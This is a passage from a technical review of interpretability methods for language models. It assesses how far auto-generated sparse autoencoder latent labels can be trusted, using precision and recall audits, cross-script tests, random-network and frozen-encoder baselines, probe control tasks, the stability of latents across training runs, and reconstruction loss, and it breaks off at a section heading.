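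Huang and colleagues audited 300 high-scoring labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 labels that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's project. To test recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one into a sentence. To test precision, they searched a large body of text for words that activated each label's neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label. They then checked the test sentences by hand and removed faulty or ambiguous ones.

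On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the things that fitted their labels, and 50 percent of the things they were active on fitted their labels. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with neurons at random. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, whose label mentioned the names of scientists, was inactive on "Stephen Hawking".

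The labels were therefore far better than chance, but they were wrong about half of what activated the neurons. Within the group, GPT-4's scores did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but those scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation.

The test was also strict because it counted any activity above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Low precision is expected if superposition makes many neurons polysemantic.

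Huang and colleagues also grouped neurons with similar labels and trained a probe on each group's joint activity. With 16 neurons per group, F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 neurons drawn at random from the same layer reached 0.69, so at that group size the labels were little help in finding neurons that carried the concept.

Part of the problem is that many labels are vague. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both. A broader reading fits more of the neuron's activity, but it also includes more foods that the neuron may not respond to. Vague labels can therefore gain precision but lose recall, and neither has a definite value until someone decides what the label covers.

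### Feature sensitivity

Low recall on a label can result from a problem with either the label or the latent. The label for Gao's neuron was too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) removes this ambiguity by testing latents without labels.

Tian and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini fifteen short passages that activate a latent and had it write ten similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Gao's neuron would probably score high, because a model shown fifteen examples of "don't stop" would write more of the same. Low sensitivity therefore suggests that a latent doesn't activate on texts similar to those that do activate it, which is odder than having an overly broad label. In early trials, they also included an automated label in the instructions, and the new texts became less likely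 to activate the latent. They attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise.

The main test used an autoencoder with about a million latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, only 82 (6 percent) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (under 2 percent) responded to at most two in ten.

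Some of the new texts may have failed to activate a latent because GPT-4.1-mini did not capture the intended concept. To check this, human annotators compared single texts with the latent's activating passages, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate it. When annotators gave this rating to a text that had failed to activate the latent, they could not see the difference the latent was responding to.

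Gross failures were rare among these latents, but Tian and colleagues had already dropped nearly four fifths of the 10,000 latents they sampled. Some were active too rarely to supply fifteen passages, and others stopped responding when the researchers shortened their passages. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining latents are probably simpler than average. The 6 percent figure doesn't cover rare latents or those that depend on a long context.

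Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million.

One known cause of missed cases is feature absorption, which *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces to how researchers train autoencoders. A latent for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" also encodes the initial S. Suppose the activation for "short" consists of 3 units along a "starts with S" direction and 4 along a perpendicular direction specific to "short". Two separate latents would have a total activity of 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent pointing along the combined direction can reconstruct the same activation with an activity of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Because the sparsity penalty increases with total activity, training favours the single latent, and the general latent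 stays inactive on "short". A hard limit on the number of active latents has the same effect, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

The latent labeled "words that start with S" misses "short", but we have no reason to think that the language model treats "short" as an exception. The information is still in the activation, but the autoencoder has divided it up in an unhelpful way. A gap in one latent is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the model's concept, and a latent with a familiar label may cover only part of the concept.

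Jin and colleagues reduced absorption, but did not eliminate it, by adding a training penalty that applies when latents with similar directions divide a representation between them.

### The same meaning in another script

People can usually recognise what they are reading about in any language or script they know. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labelled latents likewise respond to the same subject across languages and scripts. Serbian is a useful test because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other, so the letters change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

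The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, together with reworded versions that native speakers had checked. Karne ran these through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which latents were active at the last token of each sentence. The overlap between two sets of active latents, A and B, is

J(A, B) = number of latents in both A and B / number of latents in A or B or both

The overlap averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and 0.13 between unrelated English and Russian sentences. If each sentence activates 15 latents, the translated pairs share about eight and the unrelated pairs share three or four. A sentence and its reworded translation differ in language, alphabet and wording and have little in common except meaning, so their higher overlap is good evidence that some latents respond to meaning.

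Karne then selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version and had labels describing content, such as "diseases and conditions". If the label is right, the latent should also respond to the same sentence in its other forms. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did not.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
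|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the latents failed to respond to Serbian about four times as often as to reworded English. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Serbian in Latin script, but not when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic.

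The comparison with English is somewhat biased against Serbian. Karne chose the latents because they responded to English and Russian, so they were bound to do better on rewordings in those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, because Karne used neither to choose the latents. At layer 16 the latents missed both scripts about equally often, but at layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95 percent interval 1.23 to 1.48). Smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern.

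These latents sometimes stop responding to the concept of disease when Serbian text changes script, although a person who reads both scripts would still recognize it. Nothing in the labels indicates this. Karne suggests that the cause is the amount of training text. English makes up 40 to 45 percent of the pages in a large public collection of web text and Serbian less than 0.3 percent, and Serbian websites use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic. This explanation fits the order of the results, but the experiment did not test it.

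The test is also harsher because it records only the last token, so a latent that responded earlier in the sentence but not at its end counts as a miss. Karne points out that a more general latent may respond in place of the one that missed. The model could still recognise the skier as an athlete in Cyrillic through other latents. The results are evidence against treating a single latent as the concept in its label, and weaker evidence against the model having the concept.

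Even so, the latents responded most of the time in a language that was not used to select them. At layer 53, they responded to Serbian Cyrillic, the form with the lowest response rate, in about two thirds of cases. We would expect a much lower rate if the labels were made up.

### How a labeller can supply the concept

In all these cases, a label exaggerates or misstates a real pattern. Sceptics also worry that the labeller supplies the concept, by giving a familiar name to a feature that matches no concept people have.

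The usual instructions make this likely. Jin and colleagues asked their labelling model to summarise what a latent responds to in one sentence of at most 30 words, as simply as possible. The instructions did not mention that the passages might have nothing in common, or that the pattern might be too complicated for a short sentence.

Testing a label against the latent's actual activity should expose a bad label, if the test includes cases where the label is wrong. Asking another language model whether the label fits the evidence is a much weaker test, because that model was trained on much the same text as the first and is likely to make the same associations. If the labelling model is given five passages that mention money and produces the label "financial terms", a similar model will probably rate it a good fit, even if the latent responds to a grammatical form that is common in financial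 news.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in their own work in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. At the company Guide Labs, they built Atlas, a library of 33,732 named concepts for training a language model. The model Mistral Small 3.1 tagged millions of passages, and software grouped similar tags into clusters. Mistral Small then scored the clusters for coherence and named the ones that passed. They acknowledge that a cluster could form because its tags share words but not meaning, receive a confident name, and satisfy a model acting as judge, even though no person would recognise the concept. Because the same model wrote the tags, scored the clusters and named them, nothing in those steps would have revealed such a cluster.

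### Human checks on machine labels

Madsen and colleagues therefore asked people. For each concept c, they listed the words w that are most over-represented in its passages:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Here P(w | c) is how common the word is in passages that have the concept, and P(w) is how common it is in general. In the first phase, nine annotators saw these lists for 100 concepts, without the machine's labels. They named each concept themselves and rated how recognisable it was from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 in 55 percent of responses, a 3 in 27 percent, and a 1 or 2, meaning incoherent or noisy, in 17 percent.

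In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name.

| Source of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The names borrowed from other concepts scored much lower, even though they came from the same library and were presumably just as fluent. The annotators were therefore not simply rewarding fluent wording, and the machine-generated names fitted the word lists at least as well as the human-written ones.

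The first phase is less reassuring. Every concept in Atlas has a definite name, but people fairly often answered that they saw no clear concept when they had that option. They were judging from lists of words, which are poorer evidence than the passages themselves, so some of these concepts may be clearer than they looked. But a reader who has only the names cannot tell which concepts people could recognise.

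Atlas also can't settle whether labellers impose human categories on latents. Its clusters consist of tags that a language model wrote in ordinary English, so the clusters were built from human categories before anyone named them. A latent, however, comes from a network's activations and might follow a pattern that no English tag expresses.

Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the work of the labelling model and the judge on 30 latents. For each latent, they read the activating passages, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it, making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3 percent of the time. The correlation between the scores each person gave the latents and the model's scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

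The match rate between people and GPT-5-mini is impressive, but partly because some of the questions were easy. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round or circular shapes, and nine of the 15 passages don't mention any. Any two sensible judges would reject all nine. If that proportion is typical, 270 of the 450 predictions were almost certain to match, and people and GPT-5-mini agreed on roughly 93 percent of the other 180, since about 12 predictions differed in all. One of the harder passages mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition, so a judge has to decide whether the latent responds to the word or the shape.

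Easy questions affect the correlation less, because it depends on which latents score higher than others. A correlation of 0.74 means that the human scores account for about 55 percent of the variation in the model's scores. With only 30 latents, an annotator with a measured correlation of 0.74 could plausibly have a true correlation anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

High agreement would show that GPT-5-mini is a reasonable substitute for a person, which is useful because people can't label millions of latents. But for the labels to count as evidence of shared concepts, the people must also be right, and agreement doesn't establish that. If 30 out of 100 labels were wrong but plausible, two judges who accepted every plausible label would agree on all 100.

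People and language models have several reasons to make the same mistakes. The models learned from human writing, so they tend to pick out the same patterns as people. In the study by Jin and colleagues, both also received the same passages and nearly the same instructions, including the request for one short, simple sentence, and made predictions about the same test passages. If a feature responded to "stop" only when it came with "don't", and no test passage contained "stop" without "don't", people and models could both choose the label "stop" and predict every answer correctly.

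Comparing different judges gives some idea of how much their errors overlap. Using the intruder test, which needs no written labels, Paulo and Belrose found correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 among the scores of four stronger language models. The models' scores correlated less with the human scores, at 0.77 to 0.84. The models may share biases that people lack, but the human scores also contain more chance variation, which by itself lowers the correlation, because the human judge answered only 10 to 20 questions per latent while the models answered 100.

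Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly scored the latents lower than the human judge did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that language models are not finding convoluted patterns in the latents that people can't see. That makes machine judges safer to use, but less useful for finding concepts foreign to people. If a latent followed a pattern that neither people nor language models could recognise in its passages, both would give it a low score, and their agreement would look like good evidence that the latent meant nothing.

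## Whether readable features come from the model or from the method

Even an accurate label may describe something that a network never learned. A latent that is active only on the word "man" is correctly labeled "the word 'man'", but it may exist simply because that word occurs in the text. Researchers can check this by replacing something learned with something random and repeating the analysis. If the results look the same, they don't depend on learning.

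### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal model and on four altered versions of it:

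- Fully randomised: They replaced every weight with a random number, but kept the average and spread of each group of weights as in the trained model.
- Randomised except for the embeddings: They did the same but kept the trained numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output.
- Untrained: They used the model as it was before its training began.
- Noise control: They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the model had no way to recognise a word.

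They drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and tested the labels mainly by fuzzing. They reported the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, rather than accuracy. Guessing gives a probability of 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of randomised networks about as well as those of trained ones. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but this gap narrowed as model size increased.

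If the labeller's labels passed the test on any input, they would also have scored well in the noise control, and they did not. Most of the labels for random networks were therefore probably accurate rather than the result of generous labelling. A high average label score is about as likely for a large Pythia model with random weights as for a trained one, so it can't show that the latents stand for learned concepts.

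### Sparse structure in text

Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse before a network processes it, because most words and topics are absent from any given passage. Suppose that an input x is a mixture of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is the direction of one item, and z records how much of each item is present, so nearly all of its entries are zero. A random layer that multiplies the input by a matrix W produces

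Wx ≈ (WD)z

The directions have changed but z has not, so an autoencoder trained on the output could recover the same items. In the simplest case, the items are tokens. Even a fully randomised network gives each token the same embedding every time it occurs. The noise control removes this consistency.

Real networks also contain steps other than multiplication. Heap and colleagues passed made-up sparse data through a small random network with such steps, and the output still looked sparse. The output was also fairly sparse when the input was not, so random networks may add some sparsity themselves. They did not determine whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in Pythia.

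On this account, the autoencoder's latent for a word describes the random network correctly, because the network does pass on which word it received. But nobody would call this a concept that the network has formed.

### What random networks lack

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract latents, and they looked for a simple way to measure this. They calculated how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens:

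H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

Here π(v) is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token v. The entropy is 0 for a latent active on only one token, and log 8, or about 2.1, for a latent whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens.

In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. So latents in random networks mostly respond to one or a few tokens, at any depth. This distinction is useful, but entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents were active on many unrelated tokens. We have little reason to call a latent abstract unless it has both high entropy and a label that passes a test.

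Results from random networks can explain only some readable latents. Templeton and colleagues' latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to photographs and to text in several languages. There is no apparent reason why a fully randomised network would represent these inputs in the same direction, since they have almost nothing in common except their subject. The same applies to the latent for functions that add numbers. The results give us more reason to doubt the many latents that are active on single words, which can make up a large part of a random sample. Heap and colleagues say that, anecdotally, a significant proportion of latents are active on only one or a few distinct tokens.

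Heap and colleagues also discuss two earlier experiments in which trained and random networks differed clearly. In one, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that board games are very different from language. Sparse structure in text tends to match concepts because a rare word like "serendipitous" has a definite meaning, but a useful chess concept, such as a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once), need not be rare.

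That reply explains the difference, but it also implies that chess is the fairer test. If the data don't supply the concepts in sparse form, an autoencoder that finds them in a trained network but not in a random one has probably found something the network learned.

In the other experiment, by Bricken and colleagues, label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. This fits the results for the smallest Pythia models. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents become more specific as autoencoders grow with the models, which makes the latents' activity easier to predict from a label. If so, the gap between trained and random models may narrow with size partly because both approach the maximum fuzzing score, where the score can no longer measure how much they differ.

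### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The encoder is the part that computes how active each latent is, and the decoder holds the latents' directions. They trained three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: The directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
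- Soft-frozen decoder: The directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.
- Frozen encoder: The encoder's weights keep their random starting values. Training can adjust only the threshold at which each latent becomes active and the directions in the decoder.

The table shows their results for one type of autoencoder, with 73,728 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. For probing, the researchers picked the one latent that best separated examples with some property, such as positive sentiment, from those without it, and trained a classifier on that latent. Guessing would score 0.5. For editing, they tried to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as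 the language people speak there.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matched the trained autoencoders on every measure. They report that the baselines match trained autoencoders on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these figures use the best baseline for each measure, which was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for label scores and editing. Across two language models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

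The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. Suppose a latent starts in the direction (1, 0) and a feature of the model lies at right angles to it, at (0, 1). The latent can turn as far as (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and 0.6 with the feature. A similarity of 0.6 is far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A latent can respond to a feature without pointing exactly along it, although Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of exact alignment with a given feature.

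This freedom also improves reconstruction. A frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions as the soft-frozen one explained 0.43 of the variance, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.85 for the fully trained one. The small turns that the constraint allows therefore closed about five sixths of the gap between the frozen and fully trained decoders. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced explained variance to 0.69 but changed probing and editing much less.

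For labels, the frozen encoder is the strictest baseline, because the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is what a label describes. About 30 percent of its latents had labels that scored above 0.7. The average across all its latents therefore can't have been higher than 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, well below the trained autoencoder's 0.90. Training the encoder makes latents more readable, although a fair number are readable without it.

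The small gap between 0.87 and 0.90 would be hard to interpret in any case, because Korznikov and colleagues computed the label scores only once. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concluded that such scores vary more with how features are labelled and scored (the text sample, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label) than with the autoencoder.

The frozen baselines also do not show that the readable features are independent of learning, because Gemma itself was fully trained. Even a random direction in a trained model can pick out texts with something in common, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Researchers can use frozen autoencoders to test whether a particular set of latents is special, but they have to randomise the language model to test whether the features depend on its training.

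Some scores do distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and compared latents with concepts annotated in the images. These scores fell sharply when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoders. On another measure in the same comparison, the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones. Human annotations seem a better basis for claims about shared concepts than an average label score, though they cover only concepts that someone thought to annotate.

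### Control tasks for probes

Probes need a similar check, because a classifier can learn a property from its training examples even if the network doesn't represent it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To test a probe for parts of speech, for example, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network can't have learned these assignments, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them word by word.

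They defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between two accuracies (this has nothing to do with the selectivity of a neuron for a class of images):

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a complicated probe identifies parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy and the random assignments with 92 percent, while a simple probe scores 95 and 65 percent. The complicated probe's selectivity is 5 points and the simple probe's is 30. The simple probe is better evidence that the network represents parts of speech, although it is slightly less accurate at identifying them.

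Judging probes by their selectivity instead of their accuracy can change which part of a network seems to hold a concept. A probe is selective if it predicts real labels much better than randomly assigned ones. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but those on the second layer were much more selective.

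Control tasks guard against probes that memorise, but they were not designed for the newer risk that comes from searching a large set of latents for the one that best predicts a concept. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, which would explain why frozen autoencoders do so well on probing. When they let the classifier use five latents instead of one, the trained autoencoder's lead over the frozen decoder grew, with scores of 0.85 and 0.80. A probe on latents therefore needs both a control task and a comparison with a frozen autoencoder.

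### Whether the same latents come back

Another way to tell learned features from accidents is to retrain the autoencoder from different random weights. If the same latents appear, the starting weights can't be the cause.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on the same data for several language models. The order of an autoencoder's latents is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30 percent of latents were shared between two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained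 on the same part of Llama 3 8B.

Seventy percent of latents had no match in the other autoencoder, which is a serious problem for the idea that an autoencoder lists a model's features. In a smaller experiment on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of latents were still unique to one autoencoder after comparison with eight others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up activations, and that other divisions are possible.

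Yet 30 percent of latents reappeared from different starting points, far more than chance would produce. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions in a space as large as Gemma's would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09, though real activations are concentrated in certain directions, which raises the chance level somewhat.

On Pythia 160M, latents that appeared in more of the autoencoders were also easier to label, with higher detection scores on average. But many unshared latents were readable too. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.865, yet its similarity to its partner in another autoencoder was only 0.10. So although the label describes the latent well, a second training run might not have produced that latent.

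Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for a similar type of autoencoder. Their figure is the average similarity of matched pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of latents that pass a threshold. If 70 percent of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, but 30 percent of latents would have no good match. Autoencoder size also matters, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger autoencoders.

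The most detailed results come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated for each latent in one of them how likely it was to reappear:

p = (number of other autoencoders with a similar latent) / 95

A latent counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if p was at most 0.05. About 52 percent were stable and 10 percent unstable. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly made up for unstable latents being active less often.

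The labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 32.0 percent of those for stable ones. Unstable latents more often responded to fragments of spelling or punctuation, and stable ones to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related words.

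Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, though the labels could still get high detection scores. Measuring stability therefore revealed a difference that the labels would not have shown. The collapse is somewhat surprising, because if random networks preserve the sparse structure of text, latents for single words might be expected to recur in every run. One guess is that each run grouped the tokens differently, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the autoencoder had far fewer latents.

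An unstable latent may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different autoencoders lie in much the same region of the activation space, even though their individual directions differ. To see how this can happen, they generated synthetic data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 nearly every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and each training run produced a different set. If a model represents something in such a plane, the plane comes from the model, but the labelled directions within it depend partly on chance.

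Researchers can make latents more stable without making them look more readable. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights when training autoencoders on Pythia-70M. The penalty increased the share of latents common to three training runs and roughly doubled the success rate of steering the model with latents, but the average label score hardly changed. The average label score is therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found something reliable.

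### Evidence that doesn't need names

A computer checks whether a latent recurs by comparing two lists of numbers, so nobody has to recognise what the latent responds to. Recurrence therefore avoids the bias towards familiar things that affects searching and labelling. This makes it a good test of whether networks converge on the same features, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show that people share those features. For example, the image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found work for different networks but mean nothing to people.

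Finding the same features in separately trained autoencoders is also a much weaker result than finding them in different models. Gerasimov and colleagues gave every autoencoder activations from the same GPT-2, in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Convergence between minds requires different models to form the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that identified corresponding latents in language models with different architectures. This supports Olah's claim of universality, but those models may still have learned from similar text.

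Comparisons of this kind can also mislead if the autoencoders' random starting weights are not independent. Researchers using a public collection of autoencoders reported good matches between latents in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team behind the collection that every autoencoder in it had started from the same random seed. They think the good matches probably depend on that shared seed.

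### What each type of autoencoder assumes

Latents may also recur because every training run uses the same type of autoencoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each type can detect only concepts whose activations have a certain shape.

In a standard sparse autoencoder, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Suppose a model represents temperature along a line, from cold through lukewarm to hot. No latent can be active only on lukewarm things, because any threshold that includes them also includes everything hot or everything cold. The model may represent the ordinary human concept "lukewarm" well, but the autoencoder would have no latent for it alone.

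TopK autoencoders are built on a different assumption, that concepts differ in direction. They keep only a fixed number of the most active latents, so each latent is active in a wedge of directions. They have trouble separating concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the centre. The fixed number is also a limitation because some concepts vary in many more ways than others. In synthetic data, Hindupur and colleagues found large reconstruction errors for concepts that varied in more ways than the fixed number of latents.

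SpaDE, a new type of autoencoder, has latents that respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. It can use few latents for simple concepts and many for complicated ones. In its designers' experiments, it picked out concepts that the standard types had failed to separate. A concept missing from one autoencoder may therefore appear in another, and a concept that appears in a hundred autoencoders of the same type may do so partly because it suits that type.

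The type of autoencoder also affects how often latents recur. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, 81 percent of latents were stable in autoencoders with the ordinary sparsity penalty, compared with 52 percent in TopK autoencoders with about the same number of active latents. But the autoencoders with the ordinary penalty explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). In synthetic data, where Song and colleagues knew the number of features and gave the autoencoders exactly that many latents, TopK autoencoders instead recovered the features much better than standard ones. Researchers don't know the right number of latents for a real language model, so latents can recur often even when the method misses some features.

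### Recurrence and the data

A latent can recur in every autoencoder and every model and still reflect the text more than what the models do with it. A thought experiment from an online discussion of autoencoders describes a network that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers for properties like furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws the animal from those numbers. If researchers train an autoencoder on the second half while people request many different animals, they may well find a latent for giraffes, because requests for giraffes produce a tight cluster of activations. This latent would be readable, would probably recur, and would appear in any similar network, even though the second half draws from the fifty numbers and does not use the category "giraffe".

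Someone in the same discussion objected that language models are unlike this network because they perform a vast number of tasks, but only a few at a time. Features for particular tasks would then be rare in the model's computation as well as in the text, and a method that looks for rare features could find the right ones. This makes it more likely that autoencoders find features that a language model uses, but it doesn't establish that any particular latent is one of them.

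The choice of text for the autoencoder raises the same problem. Suppose developers trained a language model without Wikipedia, and researchers trained an autoencoder on its activations on text that included Wikipedia pages. The autoencoder might form a latent for Wikipedia's style of citation. Every time researchers repeated the autoencoder training with those pages, the latent could appear again, even though the language model's training data contained no such citations.

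Comparing models that learned from different data would help separate these explanations. Two language models trained on the same web pages could share a feature because the pages contain it. The human chess concepts in AlphaZero are harder to explain this way, although they could still reflect the positions that the rules of chess produce. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, shared concepts should come from this kind of structure.

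## What sparse autoencoders leave out

Random baselines and retraining test the latents an autoencoder extracts, but not the part of each activation it fails to reconstruct. Researchers call this part dark matter. If it mostly contains things that people would find strange, much of the model would still be unfamiliar to us even if every latent had a perfect label.

### How much the reconstruction loses

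An autoencoder's explained variance compares its reconstruction error, x − x̂, with the variation in the activations themselves:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the autoencoder does no better than predicting the average.

An autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still miss many features, because rare features contribute very little to it. A feature that has a strength of 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest adds p(1 − p) to the variance. A feature on one token in ten adds 0.09, and a feature on one token in 100,000 adds about 0.00001. If features occur independently, 9,000 rare features add about as much as one frequent feature. An autoencoder that captured ten frequent features and missed 9,000 rare ones would therefore explain about 91 percent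 of the variance.

Explained variance also ignores whether the model uses what is missing. To find out, researchers insert the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts text. They often report the result as the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

The fraction of loss an autoencoder recovers is (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L), where L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If L is 2, L_zero is 10 and L_SAE is 2.2, the autoencoder recovers 97.5 percent of the loss. But developers might need ten times as much computing power to train a model with a loss of 2 as one with a loss of 2.2.

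The damage is clearer when measured in computing power, as in Bushnaq's estimate. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstruction was inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power, according to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025).

When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces GPT-4's activations, the model performs about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power improves loss only slightly, so even a modest reconstruction error is equivalent to losing a large share of the training. The result therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder missed 90 percent of GPT-4's concepts. But that small improvement in loss separates a strong model from a weaker one, so the part the autoencoder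 loses may be what most interests researchers who want to know how a strong model thinks.

### A test with known features

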